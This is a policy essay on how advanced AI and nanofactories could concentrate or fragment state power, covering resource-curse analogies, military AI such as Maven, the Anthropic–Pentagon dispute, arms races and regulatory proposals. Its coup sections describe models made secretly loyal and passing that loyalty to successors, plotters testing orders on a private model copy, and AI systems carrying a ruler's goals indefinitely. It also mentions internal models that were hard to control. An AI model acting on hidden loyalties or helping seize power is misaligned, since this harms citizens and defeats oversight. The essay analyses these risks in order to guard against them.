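Some governments already depend less on their citizens because most of their revenue comes from oil or other natural resources. A government that earns its money from oil wells gains little by educating people who don't work on them. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large body of research that links oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. Oil may not explain all of that link, since many oil states were autocracies before anyone found the oil. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to make governments in many more countries less dependent on their citizens.

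Oil states also differ widely. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

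Eibl and Hertog found that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, was fighting a serious rebellion when he took power in 1970. An autocrat with robot soldiers would have much less to fear from a revolt, so Oman's example gives little reason to expect kindness from him. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who grants benefits under threat can take them away once the threat has passed.

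Norway is a better reason for hope. It gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Other countries may struggle to copy Norway. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll suggest that rules for saving oil money may result from politicians' willingness to spend it wisely, rather than cause it. Norway's government also needs its people for most of its revenue, and for its army and civil service. Saudi Arabia's government gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, but even its rulers need human police. Oil states can therefore show what happens when a government needs less tax from its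 people, but no government has yet stopped needing them to staff its army, police and civil service.

Drago and Laine propose a useful warning sign, which is a rise in the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies and the businesses that use their systems. If that share grew to match oil's in Norway or Saudi Arabia, governments would have much less financial reason to invest in people. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country.

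### Coups without soldiers

A state that needs fewer people could also be easier to seize. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Coups are rare in established democracies because most soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. Anyone the plotters recruit might also report them, just as an employee might report a large firm's tax fraud.

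A head of state with robot soldiers could stage a coup without recruiting anyone, and he might not have planned one when he bought them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country rushes to deploy military robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. When his orders break the law, the robots sometimes obey them.

The head of an AI company could seize power more secretly. He could tell the AI systems that develop the company's next model to make it secretly loyal to him. Each model would pass this loyalty on to its successor, until an army bought one to control its weapons. Researchers have already trained models with hidden goals as an experiment, but in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to detect. Such deception becomes more dangerous if AI does most of the development work and few people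 check it.

A small group might also use exclusive access to the best AI to hack robots that other people control. This has become more realistic since OpenAI's newest models beat Britain's hardest hacking test. But an army's network would be better protected than the one in the test. No army has yet replaced its infantry with robots either, so someone who hacked a country's military drones would still have to deal with its soldiers.

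### How a regime might make itself permanent

Dictators grow old, and their allies fight over who will succeed them. Even a party that spends decades selecting loyal officials can promote a leader who loosens its hold on the country, as the Soviet Communist Party did with Mikhail Gorbachev. Forethought argues that a ruler with advanced AI could replace everyone, including his closest allies, with systems that would keep pursuing his goals long after his death. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI-enabled autocracy among the developments that could force the world to make hard-to-reverse decisions within a few years.

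Copying would make a dictatorship enforced by AI different from earlier ones. Suppose a ruler trains an AI model to enforce his rules and keeps seven copies in different places. Each copy independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year. If computers compare the copies every year and restore any that differ from the majority, the original is safe unless at least four fail in the same year. That would happen about once in three million years.

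Identical copies of the AI model would protect the regime only against random damage, because they share every weakness. An attacker who learned how to trick one could trick them all. Without updates, the model would fall behind foreign technology and might misapply its instructions to situations the ruler never imagined. But any update could change the model's goals, and whoever wrote the update would have an opportunity to take over. Foreign armies could also overthrow the regime unless it dominated them. AI could plausibly let a dictatorship outlast its founder by centuries, but nobody can show that it would last forever.

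### Maven and the war in Iran

Some military work already needs far fewer people. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. It marks possible targets and suggests weapons, and users can order strikes from the same screen. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven in army exercises matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The paper omits the operational details, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, and if a team of 20 split these evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

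The United States used Maven on a much larger scale when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before. The armed forces still need many people to carry out such strikes, including crews, mechanics and people to load the bombs. CSIS estimates from earlier figures that Maven itself has about 80,000 users.

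The strikes also failed to make Iran give in. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit 13,000 targets within a month. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. A government can destroy buildings with a small staff, but destroying them doesn't by itself make people obey.

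On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed but military intelligence had not properly updated its record. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders can't yet tell how to divide the blame between the software and the people using it.

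A team of 20 has fewer people who might question a target than a team of 2,000, and less time to do it. But a large staff does not guarantee good judgement. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner without using AI, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI could speed up this kind of mistake if it copied the way armies already work.

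### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon plans to rely more on machines. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, that would spread drones and robots throughout the armed forces. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the army is creating its own command and wants several kinds of autonomous weapons and vehicles in service by fiscal year 2028. The army's order also adds drone and robotics specialists to all units that could use them, so at least at first, these machines will create some military jobs as well as replace others.

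The main command doesn't exist yet. Hegseth wants it by October 2027, and the president can create it without a new law. But Congress still has some control over how the command develops. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers Hegseth described may need legislation.

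American policy allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the policy in 2023 called it a myth that a human must approve every attack. Some of these weapons need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before development and one before use. The policy also says that commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but people can disagree about what is appropriate.

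### People who can still refuse

Even a highly automated army needs people to build and supply its machines, and some of those people may refuse. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's work on Maven. Several engineers resigned, and Google let the contract expire. But according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Maven continued with Palantir in Google's place, and Google later dropped its restrictions on military work.

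Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was similar. Its model Claude provided Maven's language abilities. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. A supplier's refusal, like a soldier's, matters most when the government can't easily find a replacement. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google meanwhile agreed to supply AI for classified networks, but a Pentagon official admitted that relying on one company had made Claude hard to replace, and promised that the Pentagon would never rely on a single company again.

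Shortages of skilled people have also limited what governments can do with the weapons they buy. IGCC's *Why Energy Dependent States Lose Wars* reports that Saudi Arabia bought 315 American tanks in the 1990s and put 200 of them in storage because it lacked trained crews. In 1977 Libya had 1,200 modern tanks but only 600 trained crew members, enough to operate 150 tanks with crews of four.

But self-driving tanks would solve this problem. IGCC's evidence from Russia is harder to dismiss, because Western sanctions after 2022 exposed how much Russia's arms industry depended on foreign supplies. A robot army would need computer chips, spare parts and electricity, and the people who provide these could go on strike or sell to someone else. Drexler's assemblers could remove much of this dependence by making the parts from simple chemicals. Supply chains are therefore a strong obstacle to a regime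 that has only advanced AI, but a much weaker one if it also has assemblers.

### Building AI that rejects unlawful orders

Engineers could also try to design the machines to refuse some orders. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to take part in coups or give other models secret loyalties. If this worked, a robot army might be safer than a human one, because it would not fear a commander or hate a minority.

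Deciding which orders are unlawful would be difficult. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the legislature and the courts may all claim that the law is on their side. Generals may not want robots that can overrule them, and an army that wrongly refused to defend the country would also be dangerous. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that a June 2026 memo from Trump called for military AI that would "respect the chain of command". The memo also restricts the use of AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans. A robot that received an unlawful order from the top of the chain of command would need a rule for whether obedience or the law came first.

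Coup plotters could also use a private copy of a military AI model to test different versions of an order until one worked. This would be less risky than asking officers to join, since any of them might report the plot. The plotters could then send the order that worked to every robot running the same model, and the robots would probably all obey, whereas some human soldiers would probably refuse because each would decide separately. Forethought suggests recording how people use such models and having others review the records, which would make this testing riskier. It also suggests that no single person should command enough robots to carry out a coup.

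A powerful leader could remove these protections. Forethought still thinks they would help, because many leaders who would seize an easy opportunity would not go to great lengths to create one.

### Terrorists and resisters

Freitas asked whether making terrorism impossible would also make justified resistance impossible. A system that stopped every violent attack on a government would protect bad governments as well as good ones. It would have stopped the German officers who tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in July 1944. Governments also tend to call their violent opponents terrorists. The African National Congress (ANC) took up sabotage in 1961, after South Africa's white government had banned the organization. The United States kept the ANC leader Nelson Mandela on a terrorism watch list until 2008.

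The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments, and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. If measures to stop terrorism prevented only violence, people could still use nonviolent resistance, which has worked more often. But nonviolent campaigns often succeed because workers strike, officials stop cooperating and soldiers refuse to shoot. A government that had replaced its workers, officials and soldiers with machines could ignore a strike and order its robots to clear the streets.

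Justified resistance would be in most danger if a government both prevented all violence and no longer needed its people's cooperation. A narrower defensive system could reduce this danger. If it detected only engineered diseases and other weapons of mass killing, for example, people would still be free to organise, strike and even fight with ordinary weapons. Its operators would have to resist the temptation to extend it to rifles, and later to printing presses.

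## Would power pass to AI companies or to one leading state?

The operators of such a system might not work for the government. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest AI models on the market, and even the United States government has to get them from these companies. A state that depends on a company for intelligence analysis or defence against hackers may struggle to control it. American officials and judges tested this in 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the limits on Claude.

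### What the Pentagon demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic let the Pentagon use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how those two limits led to a public dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits.

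Its chief executive gave a different reason for each. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) argued that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. He also argued that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would rule out very little of this surveillance.

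The Pentagon held that suppliers should not decide how the armed forces fight. Thayer (2026) defended this position for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argued that a company may turn down the government's business, but that commanders face too much uncertainty if the maker of a vital tool keeps control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable worry. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. That would be hard to do in a battle. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon.

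On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its business partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, to get Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

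Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the armed forces could not do any with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon formally applied the label, which Fortune (2026) called unprecedented. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) had said that no American company had publicly received it before. Yet the morning after the date on Hegseth's decision, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

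### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued twice because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems, but it doesn't let Hegseth forbid contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government's lawyers had already conceded in court that contractors could keep using Claude for customers other than the Pentagon.

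On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, as saying that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

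For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, while other agencies can still buy it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration saw no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

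Government pressure did not make Anthropic drop either limit, even though the company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Hegseth used the label instead of the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether that law can force an AI company to drop such limits.

Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the Pentagon of AI either, because OpenAI announced a deal to supply it within hours of Trump's order. Mythos, Anthropic's stronger model, gave the company more leverage. Seven weeks after Trump's order, senior White House officials were talking with Amodei about how to work together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly started using it.

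### Who controls a model once it is installed

Michael justified the label in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Judge Lin found no evidence for this. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot see what officers ask the model or enforce its terms of use by technical means. SpaceX has far more control over its customers because it can switch off any Starlink terminal.

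But Anthropic does shape each new model before delivering it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nobody accused it of bad faith. The episode showed that a company's training choices can keep an agency from using a model for its work, even if the company can't switch the model off. The appeals court's majority shared this worry, since Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain tasks.

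The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new model before using it, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so it would have a similar problem with any replacement.

A government could keep an old model it trusted, but the model would soon be out of date. If Chinese models stayed about seven months behind American ones, an army that stopped updating its American model would lose its lead over Chinese rivals in that time. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, while the Pentagon switched to other companies. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, so it needed that time even though other suppliers were available.

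A determined government could take over more than one contract. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, studied what might happen if the United States moved development of human-level AI into a single project under its own control. The Defense Production Act also lets the president direct the distribution of materials and facilities. He might use that power to claim so much computing capacity that private companies could no longer train leading models, even if he didn't nationalise them. Lawyers dispute whether he could do this without Congress or the courts. He would also need the companies' researchers, who could resign.

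### What companies know and officials don't

Officials can't regulate a model effectively if they don't know what it can do. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share their safety test results. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, this was the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at the most advanced AI, and companies could choose which tests to run. The rule ended in January 2025. When Anthropic finished Mythos, it briefed senior officials before letting outsiders use the model, but no comparable federal rule required the briefing.

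New York, California and Illinois have set rules for frontier AI. The New York and California rules below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit rule comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State | Takes effect | What large AI developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
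| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Follow similar rules and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year |

These laws give officials information they didn't have before, but most of it comes from the companies. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and they can't report incidents they fail to notice. The fines are also small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which the smallest of these companies would take in about every 18 hours. The Illinois audits should help more, because an outsider will check what the company says.

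The federal government can also demand information under older laws. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered both companies to hand over documents, reportedly to learn about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that the company warned the investigation might force it to change how it designs its models. But the FTC's job is to protect consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices, which may give it little authority over a model that a company has never sold.

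The most important AI models may be ones that companies don't sell. In November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that did so could use its best AI for research, hacking or investment while customers and most officials saw only older versions. California requires large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally, but the developers decide what to look for.

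A company with better AI than any government could gain great influence over officials who relied on its advice. But to rule anyone, it would also need people or machines that could use force. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a British trading firm, had about 260,000 soldiers and governed much of India. Even so, the British government took over its territory and army in 1858, after a large rebellion. AI companies have no armies, and their data centres are in territory that states police.

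### An arms race that could take a day

If states can still take control of companies, the next danger is that one state will take control of the others. The physicist Mark Gubrud argued that self-copying factories would make peace between equally strong countries much less stable. His *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) describes hypothetical machines that could copy themselves in 15 minutes. A country that had them could, in about a day, build as many weapons as its raw materials allowed.

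Each doubling that a country missed would halve its arsenal relative to its rival's. A country that started an hour late would miss four doublings and be outnumbered 16 to 1. It would catch up once its rival ran short of materials, so the rival would have only a few hours to use its advantage. Slower machines would give a late starter more time, but not much. If copying took 10 hours, as with the household machine that Freitas imagined, a country that started an hour late would have only 7% fewer weapons than its rival. A week's delay would leave it outnumbered by more than 100,000 to 1, if materials lasted that long.

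Gubrud expected trouble even if both countries started at the same time. Their small robots would mix in the oceans and in space, where nobody owns the territory. Whichever side attacked first could strike everywhere at once, and the other could respond only after a signal reached its forces. Tiny sensors throughout the sea could also find the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Those submarines now help keep the peace, because no enemy can be sure of destroying them all.

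He thought AI could cause many of the same problems without molecular manufacturing. A fully automated arms industry could build more factories like itself, though more slowly than molecular manufacturing would, and the machines that replaced workers and soldiers would not get tired or object to a war. Today's arms industries are far from this because they still depend on human workers and foreign parts.

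Gubrud concluded that countries would need a single international security system. Each could keep its own laws and customs, but they would stop preparing to fight one another and would accept intrusive inspections. They would give up much of their external sovereignty but keep most of their internal sovereignty. That division would be hard to maintain if ordinary homes had machines that could copy themselves. Every country could then build a huge arsenal in about a day, so inspectors would have to watch households as well as arms factories.

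### Trade and civil war

Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at trade. He thought fear of nuclear retaliation and countries' need for one another's goods had prevented a third world war. If every country could make what it needed from local materials, it would have less reason to stay on good terms with its trading partners. Countries would also find each other's weapons harder to count than nuclear arms, because a nanofactory could make thousands overnight.

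Trade has not always prevented war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Local production could also remove some reasons for war, since a country that didn't need foreign oil wouldn't have to fight for it. Gubrud was less hopeful, because he expected countries to compete instead for the seabed, Antarctica and space, which new machines would make worth exploiting. Neither of them tried to measure how strongly trade discourages war, so it is more convincing that the effect exists than that it is large.

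Treder also feared that countries would break up from within. Rival groups could arm themselves without a foreign sponsor or a captured arms depot, which might lead to repeated coups, civil wars and eventually many hostile "tribes". Weapons alone don't cause this, since Americans own hundreds of millions of guns and their country has stayed together. But those guns are no match for an army, and Treder was imagining groups that could match one. A national government would still start with more land, materials and energy than any rebel group, and could turn them into weapons just as fast. Already divided countries with weak governments would be in the most danger.

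### How a lead could turn into dominance

A lead of a few months matters more when technology improves faster. If the useful work that a country's AI can do doubled every year, a seven-month lead would give the leader about 50% more than its rival. If that work doubled every month, the same lead would give the leader 128 times as much. The leader could use that advantage to design better weapons, break into its rivals' networks or find ways to disable their missiles. It could also deny them chips and models so that they never caught up.

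Gubrud doubted that any country would get so far ahead. Spending more might buy a lead of a few years, but rivals would notice and hurry to catch up. Nuclear weapons would continue to deter an attack until the new machines were very advanced, and he thought democratic leaders would hesitate to attack a large country that had not provoked them. Rivals can also copy successful ideas, and growth that depends on new power stations and chip factories can't double every month. Gubrud's argument about replicators suggests an exception, because machines that could build those factories quickly would remove this limit.

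A leader might also be attacked before it became invulnerable. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote that a government project would need a plan to use its advantage without violence, taking away its adversaries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She thought this might be impossible, in which case the government should turn to diplomacy. Rivals would have more reason to strike early as the leader's prospects improved. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, point out that AI depends on data centres, which are physical targets, and that Iran has already targeted some with drones.

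### Countries that depend on foreign AI

Most countries have no prospect of leading in AI. They use models from American or Chinese companies, often on American cloud services. American firms design most of the advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Even the leaders depend on other countries. The United States imports minerals for its chips, and China has relied on American chip technology. So for now, AI is creating the kind of mutual dependence that Treder expected to disappear. A nanofactory that could make advanced chips from local materials would reverse that trend.

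Clancy and Naugle define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a country independently controls its AI, and compare it to air power. A country can buy excellent fighter jets, but if it can't build them, it will always need its supplier's help. They suggest measuring the share of a country's computing power that it controls itself. If a country can use 100 units and controls 20, its score is 0.2, and a foreign government could cut off the other 80. Oddly, the country could raise its score to 1 by giving up all the foreign computing, which would leave it with a fifth of the computing power it had before.

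*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) treats this as a problem of balance. Its model combines a country's control over data, computing, models and the values built into its AI. Data and computing are worth more together, and the added benefit is proportional to the product of their scores. For a country that scores 0.8 for data and 0.1 for computing, that product is 0.08. Raising computing to 0.5 would make the added benefit five times as large.

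The model also includes openness to foreign technology, O, from 0 for isolation to 1 for full participation. Extra openness brings smaller and smaller benefits, while the risk of being cut off rises steadily. The best level is where the next small increase would add as much risk as benefit, which works out as:

O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight a government gives to sovereignty, g and k describe the benefits of openness, and λp is the harm from the added risk. If α is 0.5, g is 1, k is 4 and λp is 1, the best level of openness is 0.25. Halving the harm raises it to 0.75. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example shows why two sensible governments could choose very different policies if they trusted Washington to different degrees.

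Several countries have started "sovereign AI" programmes to reduce their dependence:

- **India** is spending about $1.1 billion on public computing and on AI for its many languages. Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consulting firm Accenture, think it has made progress on data and computing, but has much less control over models and still depends on foreign chips.
- **Saudi Arabia** has set up a state-backed company, Humain, to build Arabic models.
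- **The United Arab Emirates** wants AI throughout its government by 2027. Its "sovereign cloud" comes from a partnership that includes Microsoft, an American company.
- **Switzerland's** public universities released a fully open model, Apertus, in September 2025. They trained it on a Swiss public supercomputer that uses chips from the American company Nvidia.

By December 2026 these programmes had given governments more domestic computing power and better tools in local languages, but none had produced a model to rival the best American ones. A country can get a stronger model by downloading a Chinese open-weight one, which nobody can switch off from abroad. It would still depend on foreign chips to run the model and foreign developers for the next version. This is safer than renting access to a model, because the country would still have an ageing model if it were cut off.

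### Losing independence without losing the state

A country that depends on foreign AI could lose its external sovereignty while keeping its police, courts and taxes. East Germany similarly had a powerful secret police but little independence from the Soviet Union. Gubrud expected poorer countries to depend on advanced ones for access to molecular manufacturing, and thought they might have to give political loyalty in return. If the supplier also provided surveillance software and police robots, a dependent government could control its citizens better than it does now, as long as it obeyed its supplier.

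States would disappear only if nobody could control a territory and persuade its people to accept their rule. If one country conquered all the others, the world would still have a state, possibly the most powerful in history. If Treder's armed groups divided up the world's countries, any group that established such rule would be a small state by Weber's definition. A lead in AI or manufacturing makes the disappearance of states less likely, because the leader would have the means and a reason to impose order.

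A single world state would also remove a check on how governments treat people, because nobody could leave for another country. About three million East Germans went west before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop others from leaving.

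## What institutions could guard against both a failed state and an all-powerful one?

Most people cannot move abroad when their government fails them, so they depend on institutions that keep the state strong enough to protect them without letting it control everything they do. Engineers, lawyers and political scientists have proposed four main ways to do this in a world with nanofactories or powerful AI: building limits into the machines, regulating their developers, deploying automated defences, and changing how governments use AI.

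Suppose 50 million households own nanofactories, and someone tries to make a pistol with one, which the law forbids. A good design would let somebody prevent this without giving them control over everything else that people make. It should also still work when a few machines are hacked. If hackers unlock one machine in a million, 50 households can make whatever they like.

### The sealed nanofactory

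Phoenix and Treder wanted households to have nanofactories that could make only approved products. Each machine would be a sealed box, and a central authority would decide which designs the machine could build. An owner could not make a pistol, for example, because the design would not be approved. Owners could still invent things, using design software that limited what their products could do.

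The new American printer laws take the opposite approach, since printers will have to block only designs that look like gun parts. A disguised gun part could get past such a filter, while a sealed nanofactory would reject it as it would any unfamiliar design. But somebody has to approve every useful object a sealed nanofactory makes. If one household in 50 submitted a new design each day, the authority would receive a million designs daily. At ten minutes each, it would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers. AI could do most of this work, but anyone who learned to fool the AI could get a pistol approved.

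The authority would have enormous power over ordinary life. It could refuse to approve printing presses or cameras, and if the machines reported every request, it would know who had asked for them. In *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, Phoenix (2002) called both a completely uncontrolled factory and a completely controlled one bad ideas. He argued that total control would prevent the machines from relieving a vast amount of human suffering.

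He wanted to divide the work among three kinds of organisation. "Guardian" organisations, such as armies and police forces, protect people against loss and may use force and deception. "Commercial" organisations trade honestly and compete to give customers what they will pay for. "Information" organisations, such as groups of volunteer programmers, give away things that anyone can copy. Once nanofactories existed, the police would look for dangerous devices, companies would develop new products, and volunteers would publish free designs for people who couldn't pay.

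Phoenix thought that no single organisation could do all three jobs, because its members would need contradictory habits. Soldiers have to keep secrets and obey orders, while volunteer programmers publish their work and ignore authority. Combining the jobs would also encourage corruption. A police force that sold nanofactories, for instance, would have a financial reason to overlook its customers' crimes.

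The police are the weak point in this plan. Phoenix wrote that they would need broad powers to use force against random people or property, and so had to be incorruptible. He relied partly on a code of conduct that would keep them away from trade. But police forces already have codes of conduct, and some officers still take bribes.

An earlier sketch that Phoenix posted on the Foresight Institute's website adds some outside control. It describes one international body with three branches, one for each kind of organisation. Each branch would work out its own policy and then bargain with the other two. The body would inspect military programmes, certify products and settle disputes, such as whether people could make birth control or mind-altering drugs at home. It would try to regulate enough for reasonable safety without encouraging a black market.

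The body's three branches could restrain one another, but they could also argue for months while unlocked machines spread. The body would need the support of every major industrial country and real control over who received nanofactories. If it got that control, capturing the body would be the quickest way to rule the world.

### Bans, military secrecy and civilian rules

Controls on household machines can apply only after someone has developed the machines. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, the law professor Reynolds (2003) compared three policies for the development stage: banning the research, restricting it to the military, and letting civilians do it under modest regulation.

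He thought a ban would fail for four reasons. Lawmakers would struggle to define nanotechnology without including computer chips and much of biology. Researchers could hide the work in ordinary laboratories. Officials would have to approve huge amounts of harmless research. And a ban that stopped 99.999% of the research might be worse than none, because the few remaining secret projects would face no competition and nobody would know how to defend against them.

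Reynolds was too confident about the second and fourth reasons. He pointed out that laboratories often built their own scanning microscopes cheaply, but CBN's work in 2026 still needs equipment that officials could easily find. A small secret project would also progress much more slowly than an open field with thousands of researchers, so an imperfect ban could still delay development. His argument is stronger against a ban in only one country, because that would give other countries a lead.

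A military monopoly would be easier to enforce, and the United States has tried something similar. Under its atomic energy law, some information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Reynolds retells the story of a scientist who left the bomb programme and later did weapons calculations on his own. In 1953 the scientist asked the government for a secure safe to keep them in. The request confused officials, because he had no security clearance and so could not legally know what he had worked out.

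Military control of nanofactories could push a country towards either an all-powerful state or a failed one. If the technology stayed secret, generals would control cures and consumer goods as well as weapons, and could reward political supporters with them. If it leaked, no civilian experts would have experience in making the machines safe. The retired American admiral David Jeremiah worried that restrictions would hold back legitimate companies while a few clever people in a poor country ignored them.

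Reynolds preferred the approach biologists had taken to genetic engineering. In 1974 leading scientists called for a pause in experiments that might create dangerous bacteria or viruses. They met the following year at Asilomar in California to write safety guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health turned into rules for the research it funded. Many private companies followed the rules voluntarily. The feared epidemics never came, and the industry grew.

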